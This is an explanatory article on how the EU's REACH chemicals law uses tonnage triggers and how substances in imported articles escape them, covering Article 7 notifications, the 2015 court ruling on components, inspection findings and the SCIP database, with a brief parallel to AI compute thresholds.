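# Imported goods and chemical volume triggers, and the parallel with AI models trained abroad

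## What a volume trigger counts, and what crosses the border uncounted

A volume trigger is a legal duty that starts once a firm makes or imports more than a set quantity of something in a year. Chemical regulation relies heavily on such triggers. A leading example is REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), the EU's main chemicals law, formally *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006). The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) runs it. A firm that makes or imports one tonne or more of a chemical in a year must register it by sending ECHA a dossier on what the chemical is, what it is for and what harm it can do.

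The same chemical can also enter the EU inside finished goods. A firm that imports soft vinyl flooring also imports the softener in it, but the duty for that softener is usually weaker, and often there is none. Import leakage is the general term for a regulated thing reaching the home market in a form, or from a place, that the trigger does not count. Some AI laws now impose duties that start at a set amount of computing, and they may have a similar gap.

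### Why the law counts tonnes

REACH replaced a system that treated chemicals differently depending on when they came onto the market. According to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)644-1* (2003), which reproduces the European Commission's case for the new law, firms had to test any chemical introduced after September 1981, starting at 10 kilograms. No comparable duty applied to the 100,106 chemicals already on the market by then, although they made up more than 99% of the total volume, and authorities had selected only about 140 of them for full risk assessment. The Commission proposed a single threshold of one tonne a year for old and new chemicals.

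Weight was an obvious thing to count because a producer knows its output, an importer has invoices and customs papers, and an inspector can check either without a laboratory. Regulators care about exposure, which is far harder to establish because it depends on what hundreds of customers later do with the chemical. In the preamble to REACH, the European Union justified using volume as a proxy for exposure on the grounds that volumes "provide an indication of the potential for exposure". It also cited cost, explaining that the duty to assess risks fell only on firms trading above a certain volume so that those firms could carry the burden.

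Tonnage is still a crude proxy for exposure. A thousand tonnes of a chemical that a plant consumes inside a sealed reactor may reach nobody, while two tonnes of a solvent in household sprays reach many people. Lawmakers adjusted for the most obvious cases. They reduced the requirements for intermediates, which are chemicals made only to be turned into other chemicals, and gave the most hazardous substances separate controls (authorisation and restriction) based on hazard and risk.

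Under the European Union's thresholds, a firm must supply a basic set of data from one tonne a year. From 10 tonnes, it must supply a larger set and a chemical safety report, which documents how to manage the risks. From 100 tonnes it must also propose a further round of tests, and from 1,000 tonnes another round.

REACH counts volume per firm and per calendar year, using a three-year average for substances that were on the market before REACH and that the firm has traded for at least three consecutive years. Twenty importers can therefore bring in 900 kilograms each, or 18 tonnes in total, without registering anything. The European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) considered a milder case, in which an importer keeps its volumes low to face lighter obligations than its EU competitors. It judged that the tactic would limit itself, since an importer that won much of the market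 would cross the threshold. That reasoning holds for one growing firm, but not for many small importers that each stay below the threshold.

### Substance, mixture, article

Whether imported tonnes count towards a volume trigger depends on their legal form, which can be a substance, a mixture or an article. A substance, such as acetone, is a chemical element or compound, together with any additive that keeps it stable and any impurity left over from its production. A mixture, such as wall paint, combines two or more substances. An article is an object whose function depends more on the shape, surface or design it was given in production than on its chemical composition. A plastic bucket is an article because the same plastic in a flat lump would not hold water.

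A mixture can become an article partway through production in a factory. Plastic pellets are still a mixture, and the plastic becomes an article when a machine gives it the shape that matters for its use. ECHA's *Guidance on requirements for substances in articles* (2017) follows aluminium, textiles, plastics and paper from raw material to finished product to identify where each becomes an article.

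Only people and companies established in the EU carry the duties. A manufacturer makes a substance in the EU, while an importer is responsible for import, which the law defines as physical introduction into the customs territory. A chemical plant in Vietnam is neither, though it may appoint an "only representative" in the EU to take over its importers' duties. Similarly, a company that makes or assembles finished goods, or "articles", in the EU is a producer of articles, and an EU company that brings them in from outside is an importer of articles.

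### One plasticiser by three routes

Suppose the floors installed in the EU each year contain 50 tonnes of a plasticiser, an oily liquid that manufacturers blend into vinyl to soften it.

On the first route, a chemical plant in the EU makes the 50 tonnes. Its output is far above one tonne, so as a manufacturer it must register the plasticiser. It must also include a chemical safety report because the quantity exceeds 10 tonnes. On the second route, a trading company buys the 50 tonnes abroad and ships them in by the drum. The liquid in the drums still counts as a substance, so the company, as its importer, must give ECHA the same data as the plant.

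On the third route, a wholesaler imports finished flooring. If plasticiser makes up a fifth of the weight, 250 tonnes of flooring contain the same 50 tonnes of plasticiser. The general duty to register does not apply, because it covers only substances on their own or in mixtures. For substances in articles, the European Union automatically requires registration only if their release is part of the product's purpose, as with the scent in a scented toy. Flooring has to keep its plasticiser to stay soft, so the wholesaler registers nothing unless ECHA specifically demands it. The wholesaler may still have a lighter duty to notify ECHA if the plasticiser is a substance of very high concern, meaning one that ECHA has placed on its Candidate List for hazards such as causing cancer.

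If the foreign factory in the third route had instead sold its softened vinyl as pellets for an EU firm to press into flooring, the import would have been a mixture, and the importer would have had to register the plasticiser.

Importers and EU makers of articles have the same duties, according to the memorandum on EU Monitor, but the chemicals in their products are treated differently earlier in the supply chain. When a flooring factory in the EU buys plasticiser, the chemical's manufacturer or importer has already had to register it, so the volume trigger has applied before the plasticiser becomes part of a floor. With foreign flooring, no firm subject to REACH handled the plasticiser earlier, so only the light rule for articles applies.

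### Why lawmakers went easy on articles

The light treatment was deliberate. In the summer of 2003 the Commission published a draft online for consultation and received more than 6,000 contributions, including comments from authorities in China, Japan and the United States. EU industry and foreign trade partners both objected that including substances in articles was excessive and difficult to implement. The Commission responded by addressing these substances, in its words, "in a lighter way".

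Part of the difficulty was that importers might not know what their goods contained. A wholesaler who orders flooring specifies a colour, a thickness and a price. The factory or its supplier has the recipe, and may well regard it as a trade secret. So the Commission did not require importers to declare contents, although environmental groups had argued for openness about what products contain. According to ECHA's later guidance, an importer who needs to find out has to put questions back up the supply chain, evaluate the answers, and perhaps pay for chemical analysis, which has difficulties of its own.

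The Commission also appealed to proportionality, citing "the millions of articles placed on the market in the EU". It expected authorities to concentrate on cases where evidence already showed a substance escaping from an article and doing harm. This position is awkward because the same memorandum criticises the old chemicals regime for a very similar circular problem. Under that regime, authorities could demand tests only after proving that a substance might present a serious risk, which they could hardly ever do without tests. An authority that receives no declaration of an article's contents is not much better placed to notice what the article releases.

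Trade law also influenced the drafting. The Commission listed conformity with World Trade Organization (WTO) obligations among its aims, and the preamble to REACH calls for the law to apply without discrimination between internal and international trade. Trade law limits how far a government may treat imports worse than domestic goods. That alone does not explain a light rule, since a strict one could cover all flooring, wherever it was made, but the strict rule would burden importers more. If every seller of flooring had to register the plasticiser unless someone had already done so for that use, European makers would mostly be exempt because their suppliers had registered it, and importers would bear the cost. Trade partners would probably contest that. The issue was still under discussion a decade later, when the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt) commissioned a study of stricter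 rules, *Enhancement of the REACH requirements for (imported) articles* (2015), whose first part is a legal opinion on conformity with WTO law.

The Commission had planned a general revision of REACH that would, among other things, have strengthened the compliance of substances imported from third countries, according to a paper from the Council of the EU. On 27 April 2026, Commissioner Roswall told the European Parliament that the proposal would not go ahead, as National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reported.

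### Content, process and relocation

The imported flooring is a case of content leakage because the substance crosses the border inside the product, where a laboratory could in principle find it.

Process leakage leaves nothing to find. A factory abroad uses the substance, and none of it remains in what arrives. Textiles offer good examples, since mills use chemicals for lubrication, sizing and bleaching, and the European Commission put chemical inputs at some 5.6% of the EU textile industry's turnover. A mill in Portugal buys bleach that a manufacturer or importer has had to register, at least where that firm handles a tonne or more a year. A shirt bleached in Bangladesh brings no bleach with it, so no test of the shirt's contents, however strict, would pick any up. (The dye stays in the cloth, and leaks as content.)

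REACH does count some ingredients that no longer exist as separate chemicals. Polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, are exempt from registration, but a firm that imports a polymer must register the monomers, the small molecules that a plant abroad linked together to make it. This duty applies if the monomers make up at least 2% of the polymer's weight and total a tonne or more a year, and if nobody further up the supply chain has registered them. A volume trigger can therefore count chemicals used up in production abroad, at least where the chemistry of the import shows what went in.

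Relocation leakage occurs when production moves abroad. REACH applies to manufacture in the EU even if the firm exports everything it makes, which lawmakers justified as necessary to protect workers and the environment. A firm that sells only to customers outside the EU can therefore escape the duty to register by moving production out of the EU, as Commission officials noted in a footnote to their assessment. A firm that moves but keeps selling the chemical itself to EU customers avoids little, because its importers must register. If it sells them finished goods instead, the relocation becomes content or process leakage.

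These distinctions matter for judging how serious a gap is. Content leakage can expose people in the EU, who walk on the floor and eventually throw it away. Process leakage exposes workers and rivers near the foreign plant, while the loss inside the EU is mainly commercial, since EU firms pay for data that their competitors do not need. With relocation, the exposure moves with the plant.

Three years before REACH passed, the European Commission acknowledged that importers would avoid testing and registration costs for chemicals used earlier in the production of their goods. It expected the resulting distortion of competition to remain negligible on average, because REACH would raise costs only a little compared with movements in wages and exchange rates, and because nobody had given it convincing evidence of a real problem. This forecast was about prices. Even if the distortion were too small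 to trouble EU manufacturers, a good deal of hazardous material could still enter EU homes inside imported goods.

### The parallel with AI models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train an AI model. Training produces the model's weights, a file of learned numbers that, together with some code, makes up the finished model. A compute threshold is the level of training compute at which a legal duty starts, much as one tonne a year starts the duty to register a chemical. Training happens where the data centres are, but the weights can then go anywhere. If a developer trains a model abroad, or a firm imports only the finished weights, does the duty at home still start?

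## How REACH treats a substance inside an imported article

Article 7 of REACH (reproduced in reachonline.eu's *Article 7*) sets out a firm's duties to ECHA for chemicals inside finished products. The duty to register applies to few products, and a lighter duty to notify applies only to substances of very high concern (SVHCs). The article also provides exemptions and lets ECHA require a registration that would not otherwise be due. Article 33 adds a duty to inform customers.

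### Registration where release is intentional

Under Article 7(1), a producer or importer of articles must register a substance in them if it is meant to be released during normal or reasonably foreseeable use and the firm's articles contain more than one tonne of it in a year.

ECHA interprets "intentional" narrowly in its guidance. The release must serve an accessory function, meaning a useful extra beyond the product's main function, that depends on the substance getting out. Tights with a skin lotion qualify because their main function is to clothe the wearer, and the lotion can only care for skin by leaving the fabric. Tyre dust and dye that washes out of a shirt do not qualify because they are side effects that do nothing for the user.

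A product whose main function is to release a substance is usually not a simple article. *Advancing REACH* (Führ, Schenten and colleagues, 2020), a study for the German Environment Agency, gives the example of ink in a pen. The pen counts as a container with a mixture inside, so a firm that imports pens is importing ink, and the ordinary duty to register applies to the ink.

Once a release counts as intentional, the firm must count all of the substance in the product, including any part that will never come out. In one of ECHA's examples, a company makes 100 tonnes of scented T-shirts a year. The fragrance is at most 5% of their weight, or 5 tonnes, so the company must register it.

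ECHA offers a shortcut for importers who do not know a mixture's exact composition. If a company imports 30 tonnes of scented toys a year and a fragrance mixture makes up at most 15% of their weight, the toys contain up to 4.5 tonnes of the mixture. A single ingredient can exceed one tonne only if it makes up more than 22% of the mixture (1 divided by 4.5), so the importer can ask the supplier whether any ingredient exceeds that share.

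Perfumes tend to have many ingredients, so the amount of each is usually small. In another of ECHA's cases, a laboratory found 11 fragrance substances in toys that contained about 2 tonnes of fragrance mixture a year, so at most one of the 11 could have exceeded a tonne. ECHA calculated the amount for one of them, D-limonene, and got 16 kg.

ECHA's public database does not flag registrations made under Article 7(1), so their number is unknown. Führ and colleagues expect hardly any. Few products fit the definition, and for those that do, a manufacturer or importer of the substance has generally already registered the use.

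### Notification above 0.1% and one tonne

The duty to notify in Article 7(2) applies to SVHCs on the Candidate List, which had 155 entries in early 2015, whether or not their release is intended. A producer or importer must notify ECHA if an SVHC makes up more than 0.1% of an article's weight and the firm's articles above that concentration contain more than one tonne of it in a year. According to ECHA's *Notification of substances in articles*, the firm has six months to notify from the date the substance joins the list. Articles it made or imported before that date do not count.

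As a formula, the test is:

**T = Σ (nᵢ × mᵢ × cᵢ), over every type of article i in which cᵢ is above 0.1%**

Here nᵢ is the number of units of that type the firm makes or imports in a year, mᵢ is the weight of one unit in tonnes, and cᵢ is the SVHC's share of that weight. The firm must notify if T is more than one tonne.

The concentration test comes first, and an article that fails it is not counted in the sum. If a firm imported 2,000 tonnes of goods containing 0.09% of an SVHC, T would be zero even though the goods contained 1.8 tonnes of the substance.

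The SVHC in all articles that pass the concentration test counts toward one total, even across different types of article. In an ECHA example, a manufacturer makes 134,000 plastic articles of 3 kg each, with an SVHC at 0.2%, and 360,000 painted articles of 5 kg each, with the same SVHC at 0.15%. The plastic articles contain 0.8 tonnes of it and the painted ones 2.7 tonnes, so T is 3.5 tonnes and one notification covers both. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, tells importers in *Notifying substances in articles* to add up tonnages the same way.

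For the wholesaler of imported vinyl flooring, T is 50 tonnes. If the plasticiser is a substance of very high concern (SVHC), the wholesaler must notify the European Chemicals Agency unless an exemption applies.

### The exemptions for exposure and for registered uses

Under Article 7(3), the firm does not have to notify if it can rule out exposure of people and the environment during normal or reasonably foreseeable use, including disposal. It must then give its customers suitable instructions.

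This is hard to show, because the firm has to rule out every way the substance might reach someone, from sale through disposal. ECHA would accept evidence, for example, that the substance cannot migrate out of the material, or that a sealed casing is unlikely to break open even as waste. Softeners in vinyl are unlikely to qualify, since the product's surface releases them continuously. ECHA also warns that proving that no exposure occurs may take more work than notifying.

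The exemption in Article 7(6) matters far more. It removes the duties to register and to notify if anyone, including a firm in an unrelated supply chain, has already registered the substance "for that use". If an EU chemical manufacturer has registered the plasticiser for use in vinyl flooring, the wholesaler does not have to register the 50 tonnes in the imported flooring or notify ECHA of them, even if the plasticiser is an SVHC.

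The exemption avoids duplicate paperwork, since ECHA already has data on the substance and that use of it. But ECHA does not get the quantity imported in articles. The plant's registration covers the tonnes the plant makes, and the 50 tonnes that arrived inside flooring need not appear in anyone's file.

An importer may also struggle to find out whether the exemption applies. According to ECHA, a firm has to check that the substance and the use are the same, by comparing what the substance does in the article, how it gets there and what type of article it is. For an importer, only use and disposal matter, because production happened abroad. EU manufacturers can look for the answer in the safety data sheets that come with the chemicals they buy. Importers of finished goods may have no such sheets, so ECHA suggests they contact the registrants or a trade association.

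The public record is of limited help to importers. Registrants describe uses with standard categories, and Führ and colleagues note that a single category covers all plastic articles. A registration for some plastic articles may not extend to flooring, but an importer who reads only the category cannot tell. More precise descriptions are normally confidential. The European Commission has named these broad categories as a probable reason why ECHA receives so few notifications. Führ and colleagues also found that many dossiers fall short of the data requirements, so an importer who relies on one may unknowingly break the law.

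Führ and colleagues propose writing ECHA's comparison into the law and requiring any firm that relies on the exemption to notify ECHA. Firms don't currently have to do so, which means ECHA can't tell an importer who wrongly believes the exemption applies from one who is right.

### ECHA's power to demand a registration

Under Article 7(5), ECHA can order a producer or importer to register a substance that its articles may release unintentionally. The firm's articles must contain more than one tonne of the substance in a year, and ECHA must have grounds for suspecting both that the articles release it and that the release presents a risk to health or the environment. The substance does not have to be an SVHC.

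According to Führ and colleagues, ECHA had never used this power by June 2020, twelve years after it published its first guidance on articles. The legal standard does not seem to be the obstacle, because "grounds for suspecting" requires less than proof. They argue from EU case law that a suspicion would be insufficient only if it were purely hypothetical. But neither REACH nor ECHA's guidance explains what counts as sufficient grounds, and the procedure for such a decision is unclear. The researchers suggest that ECHA probably holds back because a firm that received an order could challenge it in the EU courts.

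The exemption for registered uses also limits this power. If anyone has registered the plasticiser for use in flooring, ECHA cannot use Article 7(5) against the flooring wholesaler, however strong its suspicion. The power is weakest for common substances in common products, because those uses are the most likely to be registered already.

Führ and colleagues suggest two remedies. The Commission could publish criteria for using the power without changing Article 7. A stronger option would reverse the burden of proof, so that ECHA could demand a registration for any substance above one tonne and the firm would have to show that exposure was impossible. That would require amending REACH, and the Commission has dropped its planned revision.

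### What ECHA learns from a notification

A notification is a short form, but a firm that has to register a substance in articles must generally submit the same dossier of evidence that ECHA would require from a chemical plant. The main concession is in the chemical safety report, which is due above 10 tonnes. If the substance is hazardous, the report's exposure assessment need only cover the article's use and disposal.

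| | Notification of an SVHC in articles | Registration of a substance in articles |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | No new data. The firm copies the substance's identity and classification from the Candidate List | Data on the substance's properties, with more required at higher tonnages |
| Use | A brief description | A brief description, plus detailed exposure scenarios for hazardous substances above 10 tonnes |
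| Quantity | A range, such as 10 to 100 tonnes | The firm's tonnage, which determines how much data it must supply |
| Updates | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Checks | National inspectors only | ECHA can check the dossier |

The firm also gives its name and contact details, and the substance's registration number if there is one. Because ECHA wrote the Candidate List, all it learns from a notification is who is making or importing the articles, what the articles are and roughly how much of the SVHC they contain.

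That is still useful, because authorities need such information to decide whether a substance needs authorisation or a restriction, and nothing else in Article 7 would reliably give them a figure for SVHCs in imported goods. But the information can go out of date. A firm that notifies 2 tonnes one year and imports 200 tonnes the next has no legal duty to tell ECHA, though ECHA encourages it to.

### The dispute over "0.1% of what"

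For a product with many parts, the 0.1% threshold could apply to the whole product or to each part. For example, a 15 kg bicycle might have a pair of plastic grips that weighs 50 g and contains 10 g of an SVHC that keeps the plastic soft. The SVHC makes up 0.067% of the bicycle and 20% of the grips. If the bicycle is the article, its importer never has to notify, even after importing a million bicycles that together contain 10 tonnes of the SVHC. If the grips are an article too, their SVHC concentration is 200 times the threshold.

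National authorities disagreed about the guidance on articles from the beginning. ECHA recorded in the first version of the guidance, published in 2008, that they had not agreed on parts of the text in December 2007 and had kept to their positions in March 2008. But a majority supported the text, so the Commission passed it to ECHA for publication.

The 2011 version treated the whole product as the article. ECHA explained that an SVHC might be present at different concentrations in a laptop's chassis and transformer, but the duties would apply only if it exceeded 0.1% of the entire laptop. Five member states and Norway rejected this reading, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Articles incorporated as components of a complex product must be notified* (2015). In June 2011 France announced that it would apply the threshold to each component that met the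 definition of an article. Two French trade federations, one for retailers and one for DIY stores, challenged the announcement before France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, which referred the question to the Court of Justice as Case C-106/14.

Before the Court ruled, it received an independent opinion from one of its advocates general. *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 12 February 2015* (Kokott, 2015) sets out the arguments on both sides.

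The Commission relied partly on the drafting of REACH. Some of the regulation's restrictions, such as the one on cadmium, set limits for articles "or any parts thereof", but Article 7 has no such phrase, and proposals to add one during the legislative process had failed. Kokott did not find these points decisive. The cadmium limit came from an older directive that did not use the term "article", so it had to mention parts separately. The proposals might have failed because lawmakers thought the phrase unnecessary, or because they could not agree.

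The trade federations emphasised cost, saying that testing a shoe for SVHCs cost €2,200 to €2,400, while testing each of its components would cost €22,800. Kokott replied that the whole-product reading would not save this money if importers followed ECHA's guidance, because ECHA proposed measuring the concentration in every component and then calculating the figure for the whole. Counting by component might even be easier, since the importer would only need to know whether each part was above the threshold.

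Her reply is correct about the guidance, but it underrates what importers stood to lose. Someone who knows that a heavy machine contains a few grams of soft plastic can calculate, without a laboratory test, that a substance in the plastic makes up less than 0.1% of the whole machine. The Commission proposed such estimates at the hearing for clear cases. This method no longer works once the soft plastic counts as an article by itself.

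The strongest argument against the Commission concerned competition between importers and EU manufacturers. A firm that sold grips to a bicycle factory in the EU had to notify the SVHC on either reading, because loose grips are plainly articles, and it would pass the cost on to the factory. A factory abroad could fit identical grips to its bicycles and export them to the EU. On the whole-product reading, nobody would have to notify anything, because the rest of the bicycle diluted the substance below the notification threshold. This was a form of import leakage, and as Kokott observed, it made importing the complete product more attractive than building it in the EU.

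### What the Court decided

On 10 September 2015 the Court held that each component of a product counts as an article. REACH defines an article by its shape, surface or design and has no special rule for products that contain several articles. The Court therefore saw no reason to treat a grip on a bicycle differently from a grip in a box. *EU Court of Justice Decides on Complex Articles under REACH* (2015), a post on the law firm blog Inside Energy & Environment, summed up the approach with the slogan "once an article, always an article". Several member states already followed this approach.

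A component can still stop being an article if it becomes waste or, in Kokott's analysis, if assembly destroys the shape, surface or design that gave it its function. She thought such assembly would be rare. ECHA describes a similar case, a bicycle tyre whose casing, tread and edges start out as separate rubber parts containing 10%, 4% and 1% of the same SVHC. Heat and pressure fuse the parts inseparably, and ECHA treats the result as a single article with an SVHC concentration of 4.7%.

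Under the ruling, a producer's duty to notify covers only the articles it makes or assembles itself. A bicycle factory in the EU that buys grips from an EU supplier does not have to notify the SVHC in them, because that duty falls on the supplier, which made or imported them. An importer's duty covers every article in the product it imports. A firm that imports a complete bicycle is also the importer of its grips, tyres and saddle, since no other firm in the EU is responsible for bringing them in. The Court acknowledged that importers may find it hard to get information from suppliers outside the EU, but held that this does not change their duty.

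Every component therefore has one firm in the EU that is responsible for it. In December 2015, ECHA withdrew the examples that contradicted the judgment, and in June 2017 it published fully revised guidance, which uses the term "complex object" for a product assembled from several articles.

Dilution still matters in some cases, because ECHA measures an SVHC against the whole object if it is in a glue or solder that joins components, or in a coating applied after assembly. ECHA defends this on practical grounds. In one of its examples, a bicycle frame is coated with liquid paint that contains 1.8% of an SVHC, or about 4% once dry. Measured against the 7 kg frame, the SVHC makes up only 0.05%, so the paint adds nothing to T, however many frames the importer brings in.

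### When a bicycle importer reaches one tonne

After the ruling, the grips on the 15 kg bicycle easily exceed the concentration threshold, so the importer's duty to notify depends on the one-tonne threshold. Each bicycle contains 10 g of the SVHC. For 100,000 bicycles, the formula gives T = 100,000 pairs of grips × 0.00005 tonnes per pair × 0.2 concentration = 1 tonne. If nobody has registered the SVHC for use in grips and the importer sells nothing else that contains it, the duty to notify starts with the next bicycle.

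Few importers may reach the one-tonne threshold. Suppose four companies each import 80,000 of these bicycles a year. Each brings in 800 kg of the SVHC and does not have to notify ECHA, although together they bring in 3.2 tonnes. If a parts wholesaler imported the same 320,000 pairs of grips loose, for EU factories to fit, it would have to notify because all 3.2 tonnes would count towards its total. The ruling ended the advantage that foreign assembly had gained from dilution, but splitting the imports among several companies can still keep each below the threshold. Because the threshold applies to each legal person, a retail group that imports through two subsidiaries can bring in twice as much before the duty starts.

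ECHA's bicycle example also ends without a notification. A company imports 10,000 bicycles a year and learns that SVHCs make up 0.5% of the grips, 20% of the inner tubes and 4.7% of the tyres. These concentrations are all above 0.1%, but the yearly totals are only 5 kg, 400 kg and about 470 kg. The example involves three different substances, but even if they were the same one, the total would be about 875 kg, still below the one-tonne trigger.

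To get this far, the company had to list the parts of its bicycle, down to the spokes, bolts and rubber rings. *EU Court Clarifies Article Containing SVHC But Questions Remain* (2015), by the law firm Jones Day, predicted this kind of trouble when the judgment came out. It called the Court's approach seemingly unworkable for complex articles and warned that the approach applied immediately unless the authorities granted a transition period.

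In ECHA's approach, the importer groups the parts by material, such as soft plastic, rubber and metal, works out which SVHCs are likely to occur in each, and then sends the supplier a short list of specific questions. This is a sensible way to reduce the work, but it depends on the supplier's reply. In ECHA's example, the foreign supplier sends back detailed and reliable information. Kokott likewise assumed that manufacturers who wanted to sell in the EU on a large scale would pass on what importers needed, and that REACH's standards would spread abroad as a result. Neither ECHA nor Kokott offered evidence that suppliers do this, and the Commission had told the Court that information often gets lost along foreign supply chains or stays secret.

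### The duty to inform customers

Article 33 has no tonnage trigger. It applies to any supplier of an article that contains more than 0.1% of an SVHC, and since the 2015 ruling it too has applied to each component. Suppliers include producers, importers, wholesalers and shops. A dealer who sells 40 of the bicycles a year, with 400 g of the SVHC in their grips, has the same duty as a company that imports a million.

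Suppliers must give business customers the information automatically, while consumers have to ask for it. Suppliers must answer consumers within 45 days, free of charge. The information must be enough for the customer to use the article safely and include at least the name of the SVHC. According to ECHA, consumers can ask even if they have not bought the product, and a shop cannot simply refer them to its own supplier.

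The exemptions in Article 7 do not apply to the duty to name a substance to buyers. Even if a chemical plant has registered the plasticiser for use in flooring, the flooring wholesaler must name it to the retailer, and the retailer must name it to any customer who asks.

Kokott considered the objection that consumers might misjudge the risk and refuse to buy a harmless product. She answered that suppliers can correct such mistakes by explaining the risk properly. She also agreed with Germany that the prospect of losing customers gives firms a reason to replace SVHCs, which is one of the aims of REACH.

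In practice, the duty depends on the information that reaches each seller. Article 33 covers information "available to the supplier", but ECHA considers that the duty applies whenever the SVHC is present, even if the supplier does not know about it. A bicycle dealer who has heard nothing from the importer may therefore break the law without realising it. Sellers do not have to reply to a customer if the product contains no SVHC above 0.1%, although ECHA recommends that they do, so a customer who gets no reply cannot tell whether the grips are below that threshold or the dealer never checked.

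Under Article 33, the information also goes only from seller to buyer, so the authorities don't receive it and nobody adds up the quantities. Lawmakers changed part of this in 2018 by amending the EU's waste directive. Since January 2021, as Führ and colleagues explain, suppliers have had to report articles with more than 0.1% of an SVHC to ECHA's SCIP database, with no minimum tonnage.

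## What inspections and databases show about imported articles

National authorities inspect importers, since ECHA cannot do so itself. They coordinate through the Forum, a network of enforcement bodies that ECHA hosts. For years few of them paid much attention to articles. ECHA's *Report on the Operation of REACH and CLP 2016* (2016) records that ECHA proposed a joint action plan on articles to member states in 2013 but did not get their support. Sweden ran its own enforcement campaigns, but ECHA described national efforts in general as modest. The Forum then agreed to try a pilot project.

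### The pilot inspections of 2017 and 2018

Between October 2017 and December 2018, inspectors in 15 countries checked 682 articles at 405 companies. According to ECHA's *Substances in Articles Pilot project report* (2019), they concentrated on high-risk products and materials, such as soft plastics, cables and footwear, and looked for only a few Candidate List substances. They relied more on laboratories than on paperwork, and the inspecting authority did its own chemical analysis of 473 articles.

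Eighty-four articles, or 12%, contained an SVHC above 0.1%. Phthalates, a family of chemicals that soften vinyl, were in 51 of them. Azodicarbonamide, a foaming agent, was in 12, including yoga mats and the lining of a hockey helmet. The rate was highest for electrical goods and cables, at 24%. Among floorings, wall coverings and plastic furniture, only 2 of 71 articles contained an SVHC above 0.1%.

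An SVHC on the Candidate List is not banned from articles, so a firm could generally sell these products if it told its customers what was in them. For 45 of the 84 articles, the inspected company supplied other businesses and therefore had to name the substance without being asked. Companies met that duty for five of these articles and breached it for 40 (89%).

The failure rate for consumers was lower, at 31 of 55 articles, but consumers had asked about only five of the articles. In four of those cases, the company did not answer within the 45 days the law allows. For the other articles, inspectors seem to have counted a breach when the company could not give them the right information, reasoning that a customer would not have got it either.

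Much of the problem began with suppliers. For 32 of 37 articles, which the Forum reports as 86%, the inspected company had received no proper information from its own supplier. The Forum treated these suppliers as in breach too, but noted that many are outside the EU. REACH puts no duty on foreign factories, so inspectors can act only against the importer, the first EU company in the chain. Inspectors passed on just six of the 32 cases to the authority responsible for the supplier.

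The pilot offers some evidence against Advocate General Kokott's assumption that foreign manufacturers would tell importers what they needed to know. Inspectors also audited how 202 of the companies managed their chemical duties. Only 36 of these firms had ever heard from a supplier that an article contained an SVHC above 0.1%, although 117 relied on suppliers for this information and only 39 did any testing of their own. Only 31 had ever downgraded or dropped a supplier for providing poor information. More than a quarter did not know about the Candidate List.

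Of the 161 companies that imported articles, 22 (14%) breached the duty to inform business customers, compared with 11 of the 131 (8%) that produced them in the EU. Some companies do both, so the groups overlap, and the percentages also depend on how many companies in each group sold articles containing an SVHC. Still, inspectors reported the impression that importers did somewhat worse, and the Forum recommended more checks on them.

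Of the 40 articles that breached the business duty, 25 were components of a larger product. Under the whole-product reading that the 2015 court ruling on complex objects rejected, some of their sellers might have had nothing to disclose. Of the 132 companies that answered a question on the ruling, 63 had not yet built it into their procedures.

The consequences for offenders were mostly mild. Authorities most commonly gave written advice, which they did in 26 cases. They filed a criminal complaint or went to a prosecutor in 21 cases and imposed fines in two.

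### Why inspectors found no missing notifications

The pilot also covered Article 7(2), the duty to notify ECHA of SVHCs in articles. Inspectors found no breaches. In most cases the duty did not apply, and where it did, the company had notified ECHA.

Article 7(2) may not apply to a firm for several reasons. A third of the inspected companies were retailers, and a shop that buys its stock from an EU wholesaler neither produces nor imports it. At least 70% of the companies were small or medium-sized, so they are less likely to reach the one-tonne threshold for a substance. If a company imports soft plastic goods that are a quarter softener by weight, it can bring in 4 tonnes a year before it has to notify. A larger importer may still be exempt if someone has already registered the softener for that use.

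Much of the gap is therefore lawful. An importer can sell goods containing an SVHC for years without telling ECHA and still comply with Article 7(2). More inspectors would not change this, because the importer has not broken the law. The pilot suggests that buyers don't know what is in imported products mostly because firms break the law, but that authorities don't know how much comes in mostly because the law often doesn't require importers to report it.

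The second half of that conclusion is less certain than the first. Inspectors could measure the concentration of an SVHC in a laboratory, but they had to rely on the company, a weak source, for the yearly tonnage. For 42 of the 84 articles with an SVHC above 0.1%, the laboratory result contradicted what the company had told inspectors. A company that doesn't know its yoga mats contain azodicarbonamide will leave them out of its total, and an inspector who accepts that total will find no duty to notify.

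By the end of 2015, ECHA had received 359 notifications under Article 7(2), covering 38 of the more than 150 substances then on the Candidate List. In 2016, it said that it could not easily estimate how many there should have been, but thought the low number probably reflected low compliance. This and the more charitable explanation can both be partly true. The pilot sampled many small firms, but if many notifications are missing, they would mostly be from large importers that have never added up their tonnage across product lines.

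ECHA expected notifications to rise significantly after the court ruling. But when the Forum explained why it had launched the pilot, it still cited the low number of notifications as one reason it suspected widespread non-compliance.

### What happened when the tonnage trigger was removed

ECHA's SCIP database ("Substances of Concern In articles as such or in complex objects (Products)") has the same 0.1% threshold as Article 7(2) but no minimum tonnage, so it shows how the numbers differ without a volume trigger.

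The duty to report to SCIP took effect on 5 January 2021. Six days later, ECHA announced in *SCIP duty kicks in* (2021) that companies had already submitted more than five million notifications. That is nearly 14,000 times the number it had received under Article 7(2) by the end of 2015.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. A firm that sells forty kinds of article with the same SVHC can cover them all in one Article 7(2) notification, but it reports them individually in SCIP, where several suppliers may each report the same article. The Candidate List had also grown in the meantime.

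Comparing the number of companies is fairer. By February 2022, nearly 7,000 had submitted data successfully, according to ECHA's *7 million searchable articles in SCIP database improve transparency on hazardous chemicals*. Even if each of the 359 older notifications came from a different firm, that is almost 20 times as many. Some of these companies should perhaps have been notifying all along. Many others would have been below one tonne or exempt, and some were wholesalers to whom Article 7(2) never applied. SCIP data cannot separate these groups because submissions do not include a firm's yearly tonnage. Between the two systems, ECHA therefore gets rough quantities for very few imports, even though SCIP covers a great many articles.

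### Whether to keep SCIP

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal SCIP, arguing that it cost companies a lot and was of little use to recyclers.

Shortly before the notification duty took effect, ECHA (2020) was worried that very large notifications seemed to contain irrelevant and redundant data, and it paused the processing of any dossier with more than 1,000 components. A firm that sells a complicated machine may find it simpler to report every part than to work out which ones contain an SVHC, which produces a long entry that gives readers little useful information.

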